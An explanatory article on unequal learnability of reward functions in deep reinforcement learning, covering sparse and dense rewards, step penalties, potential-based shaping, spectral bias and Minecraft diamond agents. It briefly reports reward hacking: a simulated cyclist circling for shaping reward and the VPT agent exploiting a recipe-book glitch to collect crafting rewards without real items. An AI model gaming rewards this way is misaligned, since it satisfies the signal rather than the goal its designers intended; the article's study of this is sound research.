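# Unequal learnability of reward functions in deep reinforcement learning

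## What makes one reward function harder to learn than another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent receives a number after each action in its environment and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as it can. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and a designer can choose any rule. Even in the same environment, the same learning algorithm may succeed quickly, slowly or never, depending on the reward function.

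### Three rewards on one grid

A five-by-five board of cells is enough to define the terms. The agent stands in one cell at a time, and that cell is the state. Its four actions are to step north, south, east or west, and a step against the edge leaves it in place. These rules of movement are the dynamics of the environment. (The layout comes from a textbook example that the web page *Gridworld* simulates.) Suppose that each episode, or run from start to finish, begins in the south-west corner and lasts 20 moves, and that after every move the agent receives the number attached to the cell it is now in.

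The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) describes it by two components, the transition probabilities and the reward function. Since the two are separate, one can change the reward function without changing the transition probabilities, as the following three rewards for the same board show.

- The corner reward is 1 in the north-east corner and 0 everywhere else. Because it is zero almost everywhere, it is a sparse reward.
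- The closeness reward is 0 in the starting cell, rises by one eighth with each step nearer to the north-east corner, and reaches 1 there.
- The third reward is an independent random number in each cell, say between −1 and 1, drawn once and then left alone.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the total reward collected in an episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1, but on this board every reward counts in full. Under the corner reward, the best policies walk straight to the corner, which takes eight moves, and then push against the wall to stay there. They earn 1 on the eighth move and on each of the twelve that follow, for a return of 13. The closeness reward has exactly the same best policies, with a return of 16.5. Under the third reward, the best policy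 depends on the numbers drawn for the cells. Over a long episode, it either stays in an edge cell with a high number or moves back and forth between two neighbouring cells that both have high numbers.

The value function gives the expected future return from a state under some policy. With the corner reward, the starting cell is worth 13 under the best policy and about 0.15 under a policy that moves at random. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. If the agent plays perfectly after its first move, going north from the starting cell is worth 13 and going south is worth 12, because the agent wastes a move pushing against the edge. An agent that knows these Q-values for every state can act perfectly by always taking the action with the highest one.

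How does it get one? A common algorithm, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η is a small step size. Each update moves an estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimate for the new state, so the effect of a reward spreads backwards, one state at a time, from where the agent found it.

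On the grid, a table can hold the guesses. It needs 100 entries (25 cells times four actions), or 2,000 if the agent also counts the moves left. No table is large enough for camera images or a robot's joint angles. The alternative is a function with adjustable parameters, and if that function is a neural network with many layers, the approach is called deep reinforcement learning (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Unlike changing a table entry, correcting a network's output for one state also shifts its output for others, so what the agent learns in one state carries over, rightly or wrongly, to states it has never visited.

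An untrained agent moving at random reaches the north-east corner in only about one episode in fifteen. In the rest, the corner reward is always zero, so the agent has nothing to correct its guesses with. Under the closeness reward, almost every move raises or lowers the reward a little, which shows the agent whether it is going the right way. The random rewards also vary from cell to cell, so feedback is plentiful, but a high reward in one cell doesn't help predict the reward in the next, and the agent has to visit a cell to learn its reward.

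An agent can explore 25 cells quickly, but it cannot visit every state in a much larger environment. *Bad-Policy Density* (2021), a paper on measuring the difficulty of reinforcement learning, notes that if each state-action pair yields no information about any other, the agent cannot generalise and has to explore for a long time. At least two properties of a reward function therefore affect how hard it is to learn: how soon the agent encounters a reward that distinguishes good actions from bad, and how much knowing the reward in some states helps with the rest.

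### Three meanings of "random reward"

The phrase "random reward" covers three different things, and arguments about learnability go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The third reward on the grid is structureless. Its values are fixed once drawn, but the value in one state is unrelated to the values in nearby states. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) calls this a white noise reward and defines it by a probability distribution over reward functions. The probability of drawing a function r is proportional to exp(−‖r‖²/2), which has no term linking the rewards in different states. Here ‖r‖² is the average squared reward over the states in a dataset.

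A smooth random reward is just as fixed, but it changes little between states that follow one another. Ollivier obtains it by replacing ‖r‖² with the average squared change in reward from one state to the next, plus a multiple of ‖r‖², which makes functions with large jumps improbable. On the grid, a checkerboard of +1 and −1 has a squared change of 4 at every step between cells, while the closeness reward has a squared change of 1/64, so the smooth distribution strongly favours functions like the closeness reward. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024) gets a similar effect less formally, by drawing some of its training rewards as random linear functions of the state and others as the output of a small neural network with random weights. A random linear function on the grid might be half the column number minus a fifth of the row number, which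 is arbitrary but regular enough that a few cells are enough to work out all the others.

Ollivier's definitions also show that sparse and structureless rewards are related. The sparsest reward is nonzero in one randomly chosen state. As more such states are added, each with its own random weight, the suitably scaled sum approaches white noise. A reward can therefore lie anywhere between a single goal and a random value in every state.

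A coin-flip reward is drawn at random at every move, whatever the agent does. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0, every policy has an expected return of 10 over 20 moves, whether it goes to the corner or never leaves the start. No behaviour is better than any other, so there is no objective to learn. (Pretrained language models are a special case.) Structureless and smooth rewards, by contrast, do define objectives, though these may be odd.

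An agent can still pursue a reward function that is redrawn at random every episode. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mahankali, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds such rewards during training to push agents into unfamiliar parts of an environment. At the start of each episode, the method draws a random vector, and the extra reward in a state is the dot product of that vector and the state's features. This works under two conditions. The reward has to depend on what the agent observes, since otherwise it is only noise and does not help exploration. The policy and value function also have to receive the vector as an input, so that the agent can pursue the current episode's reward rather than an average over all episodes.

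### Measuring how hard a reward is to learn

Learnability here means how much experience and computation an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance on a reward function. It depends on both the algorithm and the reward function, so a reward function that one algorithm fails to learn may be easy for another.

One way to measure how hard a reward function is to learn is to count the timesteps of experience an algorithm needs. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines an algorithm's sample complexity as the smallest number of timesteps after which it has at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy. In practice, researchers run the algorithm several times and take the median number of timesteps it needs to first reach the optimum. If the optimum is unknown or no run reaches it, they have to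 use a lower threshold. The other way is to fix the amount of training and compare final performance. The two measures can disagree, because an agent may quickly reach mediocre performance on one reward function and stop improving, but improve slowly on another and end up near the best possible performance.

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) show that changing the reward alone can change how fast an agent learns. Their environment was a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, in which a move goes astray one time in five. They drew about ten million reward functions at random, giving each cell a number between −1 and 1, and kept the roughly 5,000 whose best policy was one particular route to the goal. They then ran Q-learning on each of these for 10,000 steps. The dynamics, algorithm and correct behaviour were the same throughout, but the agent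 came to prefer the correct actions much faster under some rewards than others. Sensible rewards also differed. A conventional choice for this grid (−0.04 per step, +1 at the goal, −1 in the lava) led to 83,666 correct actions in 100,000 steps, while a version with the same best policy but numbers tuned for fast learning led to 88,364. That gap is modest, but the task is tiny, and Q-learning stored its value estimates in a table, so the result does not include any effect of generalisation by a neural network.

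Sowerby and colleagues counted correct actions instead of total reward because a reward function can give larger rewards everywhere without teaching the behaviour any better. Their count works only when all the reward functions share one best policy. Raw return is also unsuitable for comparing reward functions that have different best policies. For example, adding 1 to the reward in every cell of the five-by-five grid raises every 20-move return by 20 without making any policy better or worse relative to the others.

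The usual remedy is to place each return on a scale between two reference points:

normalised score = (agent's return − random policy's return) / (best possible return − random policy's return)

A score of 0 means the agent does no better than random moves, and 1 means it is optimal. Suppose two agents, one trained on the corner reward and the other on the closeness reward, both achieve a return of 9. On the corner reward, random moves earn about 0.15 and the best return is 13, so the first agent scores (9 − 0.15) / (13 − 0.15), or about 0.69. On the closeness reward, random moves earn about 6.1, because a random walk drifts away from the starting corner, and the best return is 16.5. The second agent scores (9 − 6.1) / (16.5 − 6.1), or about 0.28, despite the equal return.

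In episodes of fixed length, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to every cell leaves the score unchanged, because the change cancels out of the fraction. For a coin-flip reward, the best policy and the random policy have the same expected return, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. The score's weak point is the best possible return, which is easy to calculate on 25 cells but which researchers have to estimate in a large environment. If their estimate is too low, the agent's score will be too high. The score also doesn't include how much training the agent received, so a fair comparison needs to report that too.

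### The claim that competence does not depend on the goal

These measurements bear on the orthogonality thesis, a philosophical claim that nearly any level of intelligence could, in principle, go together with nearly any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In a footnote, he limits the thesis to what is logically possible and says it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice.

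A related claim, which can be called goal-agnostic competence, is that how capable an agent can become does not depend on which goal it is trained on. Connecting this claim to reward functions requires some link between rewards and goals. The "reward hypothesis" offers one by holding that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

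In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung uses reinforcement learning as evidence, arguing that it has an analogue of the orthogonality thesis because training can make a system excellent at optimising more or less any reward function. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to pursue something as simple as a video game score. Dung adds in a footnote that there are constraints, such as that the reward must not be too sparse.

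Unequal learnability makes it harder to infer the general claim from such successes, because designers choose most reward functions with learning in mind, and an agent that does well on those has not been tested on the rest. How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about possible agents or about what training produces. Dung also leaves open whether the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks could come from an equally wide range of reward functions.

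## Why are sparse and delayed rewards slow to learn?

The hardest sparse reward is one that only a single sequence of actions earns. With A actions available at each of T steps there are A^T sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only the sequence the agent has just tried. Laidlaw and colleagues use this case to prove a lower bound on sample complexity. For any algorithm, there is an environment with deterministic dynamics in which it needs at least

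T(⌈A^T / 2⌉ − 1)

timesteps to have an even chance of returning the best policy. (The brackets mean rounding up.) The half is there because an agent that works through the sequences in some order has an even chance of meeting the right one by the middle of the list.

With 4 actions and 10 steps there are 1,048,576 sequences, and the bound is about 5.2 million timesteps. If each correct action instead earns an immediate reward, the agent has to try at most four actions at each step. Even if every try takes a whole episode, it finishes within 40 episodes, or 400 timesteps. The best policy is the same in both cases. At 20 steps, the agent needs at most 1,600 timesteps with immediate rewards, while the bound without them is 11 trillion. Adding a single reward halfway through the ten-step task would reduce the bound from 5.2 million timesteps to about 10,000, since the agent could search for the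 first five actions and the last five separately.

Few sparse rewards take this long to learn, because different sequences of actions usually lead to the same states. An episode on the five-by-five grid has 4^20 possible action sequences but can end in only 25 cells. In deterministic environments, R-MAX, an algorithm that explores systematically, needs at most S × A × T timesteps, where S is the number of states. For the corner reward, that is 25 × 4 × 20, or 2,000. R-MAX doesn't help in the worst case, where every sequence leads to its own state and S is about as large as A^T.

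### Charging for each step

If only the goal gives a reward and ordinary Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, they stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it moves at random. In a corridor where the goal is 20 moves ahead and each cell offers one action that moves the agent forward and one that sends it back to the start, the agent has to pick the right action 20 times in a row. This takes about 2.1 million moves on average, and each additional cell roughly doubles that number.

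Researchers had concluded from results like this that learning from scratch to reach a goal often takes exponential time. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a small change to the task removes the problem. The agent receives −1 for every action until it reaches the goal, and nothing for the goal itself. An estimate of zero is now too optimistic, so an action's estimate drops below zero once the agent has tried it, and the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried. Sowerby and colleagues report that the time needed grows at most in proportion to |A||S|², the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For the corridor, that product is 2 × 21², or 882, though the bound leaves out a constant factor.

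*Exploration with and without a Map*, a companion paper by Koenig and Simmons, explains why exploration can take so many moves. If each of n states has up to n actions, the agent may have to try about n² actions and make about n moves after each one to reach another untried action, for a total of about n³ moves. No algorithm that starts without a map has a better worst case. An agent that builds a map as it explores can still do better in some environments, and the paper constructs one where such an agent needs about n² moves and Q-learning needs about n³.

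With discounting, the goal reward and the step penalty both make the shortest route the best policy, so the difference in learning time comes entirely from how the reward expresses the task. The penalty's benefit is limited, however, because learning time with it is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with T in the one-sequence task. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound applies to every algorithm, including one that adds a step penalty to the reward internally.

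Some sparse rewards can be learned without extra help with exploration. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tests a method that returns the agent to its starting point at random moments to improve its search. One of the test tasks is MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the standard valley, resetting brought no benefit even when the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, because the agent reliably found the goal without it. In a wider valley, resetting made little difference when every step carried a penalty of 1, because the agent then had feedback on each move and exploration no longer limited its learning.

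### After the agent finds the reward

An agent that has reached a distant goal once still has to learn which of its earlier actions were good. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) gives an exact formula for the simplest version of this process. The dynamics are known and deterministic, all values start at zero, and the algorithm updates every state at once in repeated sweeps. After k sweeps, a state d steps from a goal worth B has the value

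V(s) = γ^(d−1) B if d ≤ k, and 0 otherwise.

The start of the five-by-five grid therefore gets its first nonzero value on the eighth sweep. Q-learning is slower because it updates only the actions it takes, and a success may carry the value back by just one move. Carrying the value back still takes much less time than searching for the goal, since the time grows with the distance but doesn't explode. The problem is the factor γ^(d−1), which makes values far from the goal so small that they barely distinguish good actions from bad ones.

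The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Sowerby and colleagues computed it for a chain of 60 states with a discount of 0.95, where the agent starts at the left end and the goal is at the right. If only the goal gives a reward, and that reward is 1, the start state has a value of 0.95^59, or 0.0485. A wasted move delays the goal by one step and lowers that value by 5%, so the gap is 0.0024. If every step instead gives a reward of -1, a wasted move adds one more penalty at the end of the walk, which discounting reduces to 0.0485, so the gap is 20 times as large. Q-learning learned faster from the step penalty than from the goal reward, and combining the two (a gap of 0.0509) made little further difference.

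The action gap can't be the whole explanation, because its size depends on the units of reward. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would give it the same gap as the penalty. Yet a Q-learner that starts from zero and mostly takes its highest-valued action would behave exactly as before, because every estimate would be 20 times larger. (Sowerby and colleagues rule out such scaling by confining all rewards to the range from −1 to 1.) On a deterministic chain, the more orderly exploration that Koenig and Simmons describe probably accounts for much of the penalty's advantage. A small gap matters more when the estimates themselves contain errors, as a neural network's do.

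Sowerby and colleagues' other measure, the subjective discount, does not depend on the units of reward. It is the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still the best one. If it is low, even an agent that gives little weight to future rewards would choose the right actions. Among the roughly 5,000 random reward functions from their lava grid that shared one best policy, those with low subjective discounts reliably led to fast learning, although the correlation was imperfect. The lowest subjective discount in the random sample was around 0.55. An optimisation program that designed rewards directly could lower it to almost zero, but the agent learned best from rewards with an intermediate value.

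They then used the program to design rewards for the 60-state chain and compared them with hand-made ones.

| Reward on the 60-state chain | Subjective discount |
|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | undefined, because the action gap is below their threshold of 0.01 |
| −1 per step | 0.925 |
| +1 at the goal, −1 per step | 0.924 |
| The same, with −0.7 at each of 19 subgoals | 0.951 |
| The same, with subgoal rewards that rise towards the goal | 0.823 |
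| A separately designed value in every state | 0.213 |

The equal subgoal rewards made learning slower than having no subgoals, while the rising ones made it much faster than the equal ones did. Giving a reward in every state did not guarantee fast learning either. When Sowerby and colleagues chose a fully dense reward with an action gap near zero, Q-learning did much worse with it than with the dense reward their program designed, even though both had the same best policy. Frequent feedback is useful only if it separates good actions from bad ones soon after the agent takes them, and an unstructured dense reward has no particular tendency to do that.

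### Delay, sequence length and density

A single reward at the end of a long game is rare and late, so it is hard to tell which property slows learning. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz et al., 2019) provides small environments in which an experimenter can vary three properties of the reward separately. Delay is the number of timesteps between earning a reward and receiving it. Sequence length is the number of states in the sequence the agent must visit to earn a reward. Density is the fraction of possible sequences that earn a reward. For example, an environment with eight states, two of which end the episode, has 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences of three different non-terminal states. At a density of 0.25, 30 of them earn a reward.

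DQN (Q-learning with a deep network), Rainbow (an improved version of DQN), and A3C (which learns a policy and a value function together) all did very well when rewards were immediate and depended on a single state. Delaying the rewards lowered performance, most of all for A3C. Making rewards depend on longer sequences of states lowered performance more than delay did. With sequences of length three, some DQN runs learned well while others, identical except for the random seed, did not.

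Reward density had mixed effects. DQN and Rainbow found the rewarding states even when there were few. A3C seemed to benefit from a higher density, but a version of A3C with a memory got worse as density rose, and Rajan and colleagues could not fully explain why. In a separate test, a different implementation of DQN did worse as rewards became rarer. They suspected the cause was its exploration rate, which stayed fixed throughout training, while the other agents explored a lot at first and less later.

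These results reveal little about how much sparsity can slow learning, because an agent in an eight-state environment soon visits every state and finds even a rare reward. Some of the apparent slow learning with delayed rewards and longer sequences is also due to missing memory. To act optimally with sequences of length n and a delay of d, an agent needs the last n + d observations and actions, but most of these agents saw only the current state. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Rajan and colleagues gave the agent a fraction of the reward for completing part of a sequence. This made training smoother, but DQN still did worse than they had expected when tested on the original reward.

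Delay also hurt performance in larger environments. Holding back rewards in four Atari games lowered scores most in Qbert, where rewards normally follow actions quickly. In Breakout, scores often didn't drop at all, probably because the ball already takes a while to travel from the paddle to the bricks.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

When sparse rewards make learning slow, a designer can add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping, but the agent may pursue these instead of the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives the example of a track where each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, a move right and a move back give a total reward of 1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by going back and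 forth than by finishing. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

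F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a higher potential earns a bonus and moving back forfeits it, so without discounting, any loop adds up to zero. The proof that the best policy stays the same takes only a few lines. The Q-function of the best policy, written Q*, satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

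Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].

This is the same equation with r + F in place of r and Q* − Φ in place of Q*. The optimal Q-function under the shaped reward is therefore Q* − Φ. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the ranking of the actions does not change. (In a task without discounting, the potential must be zero in the state that ends the episode.) Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the dynamics, no other kind of extra reward has this guarantee.

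The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Under that shaped reward, a correct action has a value of exactly zero and a mistake has a negative value immediately, so the agent never needs to look more than one step ahead. A designer who knew that function would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the number of moves remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

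*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that in tabular Q-learning, potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. Suppose one learner receives the shaping reward, and another receives only the original reward but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both make identical updates at every step, and they choose actions with the same probabilities as long as the choice depends only on differences between Q-values in a state. This also explains why a step penalty helps so much, since it makes an initial value of zero optimistic. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) shows that raising the initial values avoids the exponential number of steps just as well.

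Two reward functions can thus make the same action best in every state and still differ enormously in learnability. Part of a goal's difficulty comes from how the reward expresses it, so a report that an agent failed to learn a goal is incomplete without the exact reward function. A designer can add a step penalty without knowing where the goal is, but a good potential requires that knowledge, and a designer who supplies one has already done some of the exploration the agent would otherwise have to do.

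### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known recent test of learning from sparse rewards is collecting a diamond in Minecraft, a video game set in randomly generated worlds. The player has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep, in the right order. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human demonstrations. Dreamer learns a model of the environment's dynamics and trains its policy on imagined experience inside the model, so it can get far more practice from each real success.

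DreamerV3 received rewards for intermediate items as well as for the diamond. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) lists a reward of 1 each for a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and the diamond. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, and DreamerV3's average return was 9.1 out of 12. These rewards split one very long search into a dozen shorter ones, much as the reward halfway through the ten-step task did.

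Its successor, Dreamer 4, learns from recorded play without acting in the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that the diamond task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video, then learns a policy by imitating the recorded players, and only then improves that policy by reinforcement learning inside the video model. Imitation removes most of the exploration problem because the agent starts near action sequences that work. The reinforcement learning uses only the sign of an action's estimated advantage, not its size, so large action gaps don't outweigh small ones.

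Dreamer 4 still has rewards for 20 separate tasks, each given only on completion. Its discount factor of 0.997 shows why a reward for the diamond alone would not be enough. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value, roughly what the goal of the 60-state chain was worth at the start. A reward 20,000 steps away would count for less than 10^−26 of its full value.

Intermediate rewards in Minecraft have caused the cyclist's problem again. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier agent, VPT, which also imitated human players before training on a reward for each item. Imitation often helped it overcome the sparse reward, because people keep the tools they will need later. But the agent found a glitch. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and quickly closes the inventory, the item appears there without being crafted. The agent used this glitch to collect the reward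 for a crafting table without getting a table it could use. With enough data on proper crafting, it could make real items and use them for harder tasks such as mining ore.

Results from late 2026 show progress in reducing both the amount of experience agents need and their reliance on milestone rewards. Of the agents compared in *Embodied Graph* (2026), including DreamerV3, only one whose model represents relations between objects found diamonds within 5 million steps. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tests Mirror, an agent that does not receive the task rewards its competitors do. After about 10 million steps, Mirror made an iron pickaxe, the last milestone before the diamond, in 8.6% of episodes. DreamerV3 did so in 1.7%, even with milestone rewards, faster block-breaking and simplified crafting controls.

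## Are dense rewards without structure also hard to learn?

An agent that gets a reward in every state does not have to search for its first one. It still has to estimate values in states it has never visited, and its network can do that only if similar states have related values.

In a ring of 12 states, an agent that knows the reward in every second state can guess each missing reward by averaging the rewards of the two neighbouring states. If the rewards follow one smooth sine wave around the ring, each guess is 87% of the true reward. If the rewards are independent random numbers with an average of zero, the guesses have an expected squared error of 1.5 times the variance of the rewards. Guessing zero everywhere reduces the expected squared error to the variance itself, and no method can do better, however good the network is.

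Neural networks also take much longer to fit a jagged function than a smooth one, even with the right answer for every state. Many agents fit a value function rather than the reward itself, so the effect of a jagged reward depends on how jagged the environment's dynamics make the value function.

### From rewards to values

Suppose the policy is fixed, and let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. If the reward in the current state counts too, the value function satisfies V = r + γPV, so

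V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

On the ring, let the agent step left or right with equal probability. Multiplying by P then replaces the number in each state with the average of its two neighbours. Now let the reward be a wave that rises and falls k times around the ring, r(s) = cos(2πks/12). Averaging the neighbours gives back the same wave, multiplied by cos(2πk/12). Each further step multiplies it by the same number again, so the series is geometric and

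V = r / (1 − γ cos(2πk/12)).

With γ = 0.9, the slowest wave (k = 1) has a divisor of 1 − 0.9 × 0.866, or 0.22, so its values are about 4.5 times as large as its rewards. The fastest wave (k = 6) alternates between +1 and −1, which gives a divisor of 1.9 and values only about 0.53 times as large as its rewards. The slow wave has larger values because an agent in a good region stays among high rewards for a while and they add up, whereas in the alternating pattern a low reward follows every high one and mostly cancels it.

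Any reward on the ring is a sum of a constant and waves like these. When each state's reward is drawn independently at random, all the waves are present in equal amounts on average. Leaving the constant aside, the slowest frequency accounts for 18% of the variation in such a reward but 80% of the variation in its value function. So under a random walk, even a reward without structure has a fairly smooth value function.

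The smoothing helps less with choosing actions. To decide between left and right, the agent compares the values on either side, and much of the slowest wave cancels out. That wave accounts for only 57% of the variation in the difference between the two values. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, an agent that had perfectly learned only the slowest wave would prefer the wrong direction in about 23% of states.

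### Which patterns a network learns first

Networks trained by gradient descent usually learn the low-frequency parts of a function much sooner than the high-frequency parts, a tendency known as spectral bias. *Spectral methods*, a 2026 paper on machine learning and quantum computing, credits the discovery to two groups working at the same time. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), considerable high-frequency error often remains after the overall training error has nearly stopped falling.

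The usual explanation starts from how far a correction in one state spreads to others. The neural tangent kernel K measures this effect for every pair of states, and its eigenvectors are patterns over the states that the network learns independently of one another. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, give the resulting learning curve for a very wide network fitting fixed targets:

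error in pattern i at time t = exp(−η λᵢ t) × initial error in pattern i

Here η is the step size and λᵢ is the eigenvalue for pattern i. In ordinary networks, λᵢ falls rapidly as the frequency rises. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 1 and another has 0.01, then when the network has removed 99% of the error in the first, more than 95% of the error in the second remains. The number of inputs also matters. For inputs on a sphere, Yang and colleagues cite a loose bound that allows the eigenvalue at frequency k to shrink as fast as k^(−d−1), where d is the number of dimensions. Under that bound, a pattern with ten times the frequency could take up to about 1,000 times as long to learn when d is 2, and a million times as long when d is 5.

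Q-learning does not have fixed targets, because each target includes the network's own estimate for the next state. Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simpler algorithm with the same complication. It estimates the values of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of fixed features, V(s) = ψ(s)·w, and corrects the weights w after each batch of episodes. The learning speeds are now the eigenvalues of

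A = Σ − γΣ₊,

where Σ contains the average products of features in the same state and Σ₊ the average products of features in one state and the next. Each update multiplies the average error in pattern k by 1 − ηλₖ. With small steps, this gives almost the same exponential decay as before.

The ring shows how much depends on the features. A table has one feature per state, which is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, take a learner whose features are the waves themselves, with wave k scaled down by a factor of k to imitate a network's preference for smooth functions. (The speeds below leave out a constant factor that is the same for both.)

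| Waves around the ring | Values relative to rewards | Learning speed with a table | Learning speed with smooth features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 0.05 |

With the table, the alternating pattern is the fastest to learn, almost nine times as fast as the slowest wave, because its values depend mostly on nearby rewards. The smooth features reverse the order. When learning with them has removed 99% of the error in the slowest wave, a third of the error in the alternating pattern remains. The slow learning therefore comes from features that favour smooth functions rather than from the jagged reward itself. The same features allow a network to generalise on ordinary tasks.

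Bordelon and colleagues summarise the match between a task and a set of features in one curve, the cumulative power. They order the patterns from fastest to slowest and compute

C(k) = (w₁² + … + wₖ²) / (sum of all the squared weights),

where wₖ is the weight of pattern k in the final solution. If C(k) rises quickly, most of the solution lies in patterns that the learner picks up early. On the ring with smooth features, a reward consisting of the slowest wave reaches 100% at the first frequency. A structureless reward reaches only about a third there and 53% at the second, and does not pass 90% until the fifth.

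They tested the idea on a two-dimensional grid with a randomly moving agent, using features that each respond to one small region, as place cells in the brain do. They compared a sparse reward with a dense one. C(k) rose faster for the dense reward, and the error in the values also fell faster with 20 episodes per update.

The dense reward on the grid was easier to learn because more of its value function lay in patterns that the features could fit quickly. Density alone can't explain this result. On the ring, a reward of 1 in a single state contains every wave in equal amounts, and independent random rewards contain the same mix on average. By this measure, the sparsest reward and the densest structureless one are equally hard to learn once the agent has found the sparse one.

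The theory also refines the earlier account of reward shaping. A potential proportional to the value function leaves smaller values to learn, but the error shrinks at the same relative rate. Learning speeds up if the potential leaves a larger share of the remaining values in patterns the agent learns quickly. This suggests that a designer should use the potential to supply the jagged details and leave the smooth part to the agent, whereas a rough estimate of the distance to a goal supplies mainly the smooth part.

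The analysis by Bordelon and colleagues leaves out two changes that matter for deep reinforcement learning. Deep networks change their features during training, so the features can become better suited to a particular reward. A learning agent also changes its policy, which changes P and with it the value function.

### Simple rewards with jagged values

A random walk smooths the reward because it averages over neighbouring states, but other dynamics can make it rougher. Yang and colleagues built a small environment in which the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the reward equals that number, which is about as dense and smooth as a reward can be. The agent has two actions, and each moves it to a new state that is a zigzag function of the current one, with ten randomly placed turning points.

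Each straight piece of a zigzag covers about a tenth of the possible states but can lead to almost any range of new ones, so most pieces stretch the distance between neighbouring states. Two states that start close together are soon far apart and earn different rewards from then on. The optimal value function therefore becomes more jagged when looking further ahead, as Yang and colleagues confirmed by lengthening the horizon and by raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99.

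A network with four layers of 400 units, trained by a version of Q-learning for 400 passes over the data, learned a function much smoother than the true one. They then looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

- Training the network directly on the correct optimal values did not help, so the moving targets of Q-learning were not to blame.
- Tripling the number of layers to 12 did not help either.
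- Training the original network for 2,000 passes instead of 400 produced a good fit.
- Adding Fourier features, which turn each state into a set of fast and slow waves before the network processes it, produced a perfect fit within 400 passes.

The original network could represent the function but needed more training to learn it. Agents rarely get that much training between batches of experience, so their value estimates may stay too smooth throughout learning.

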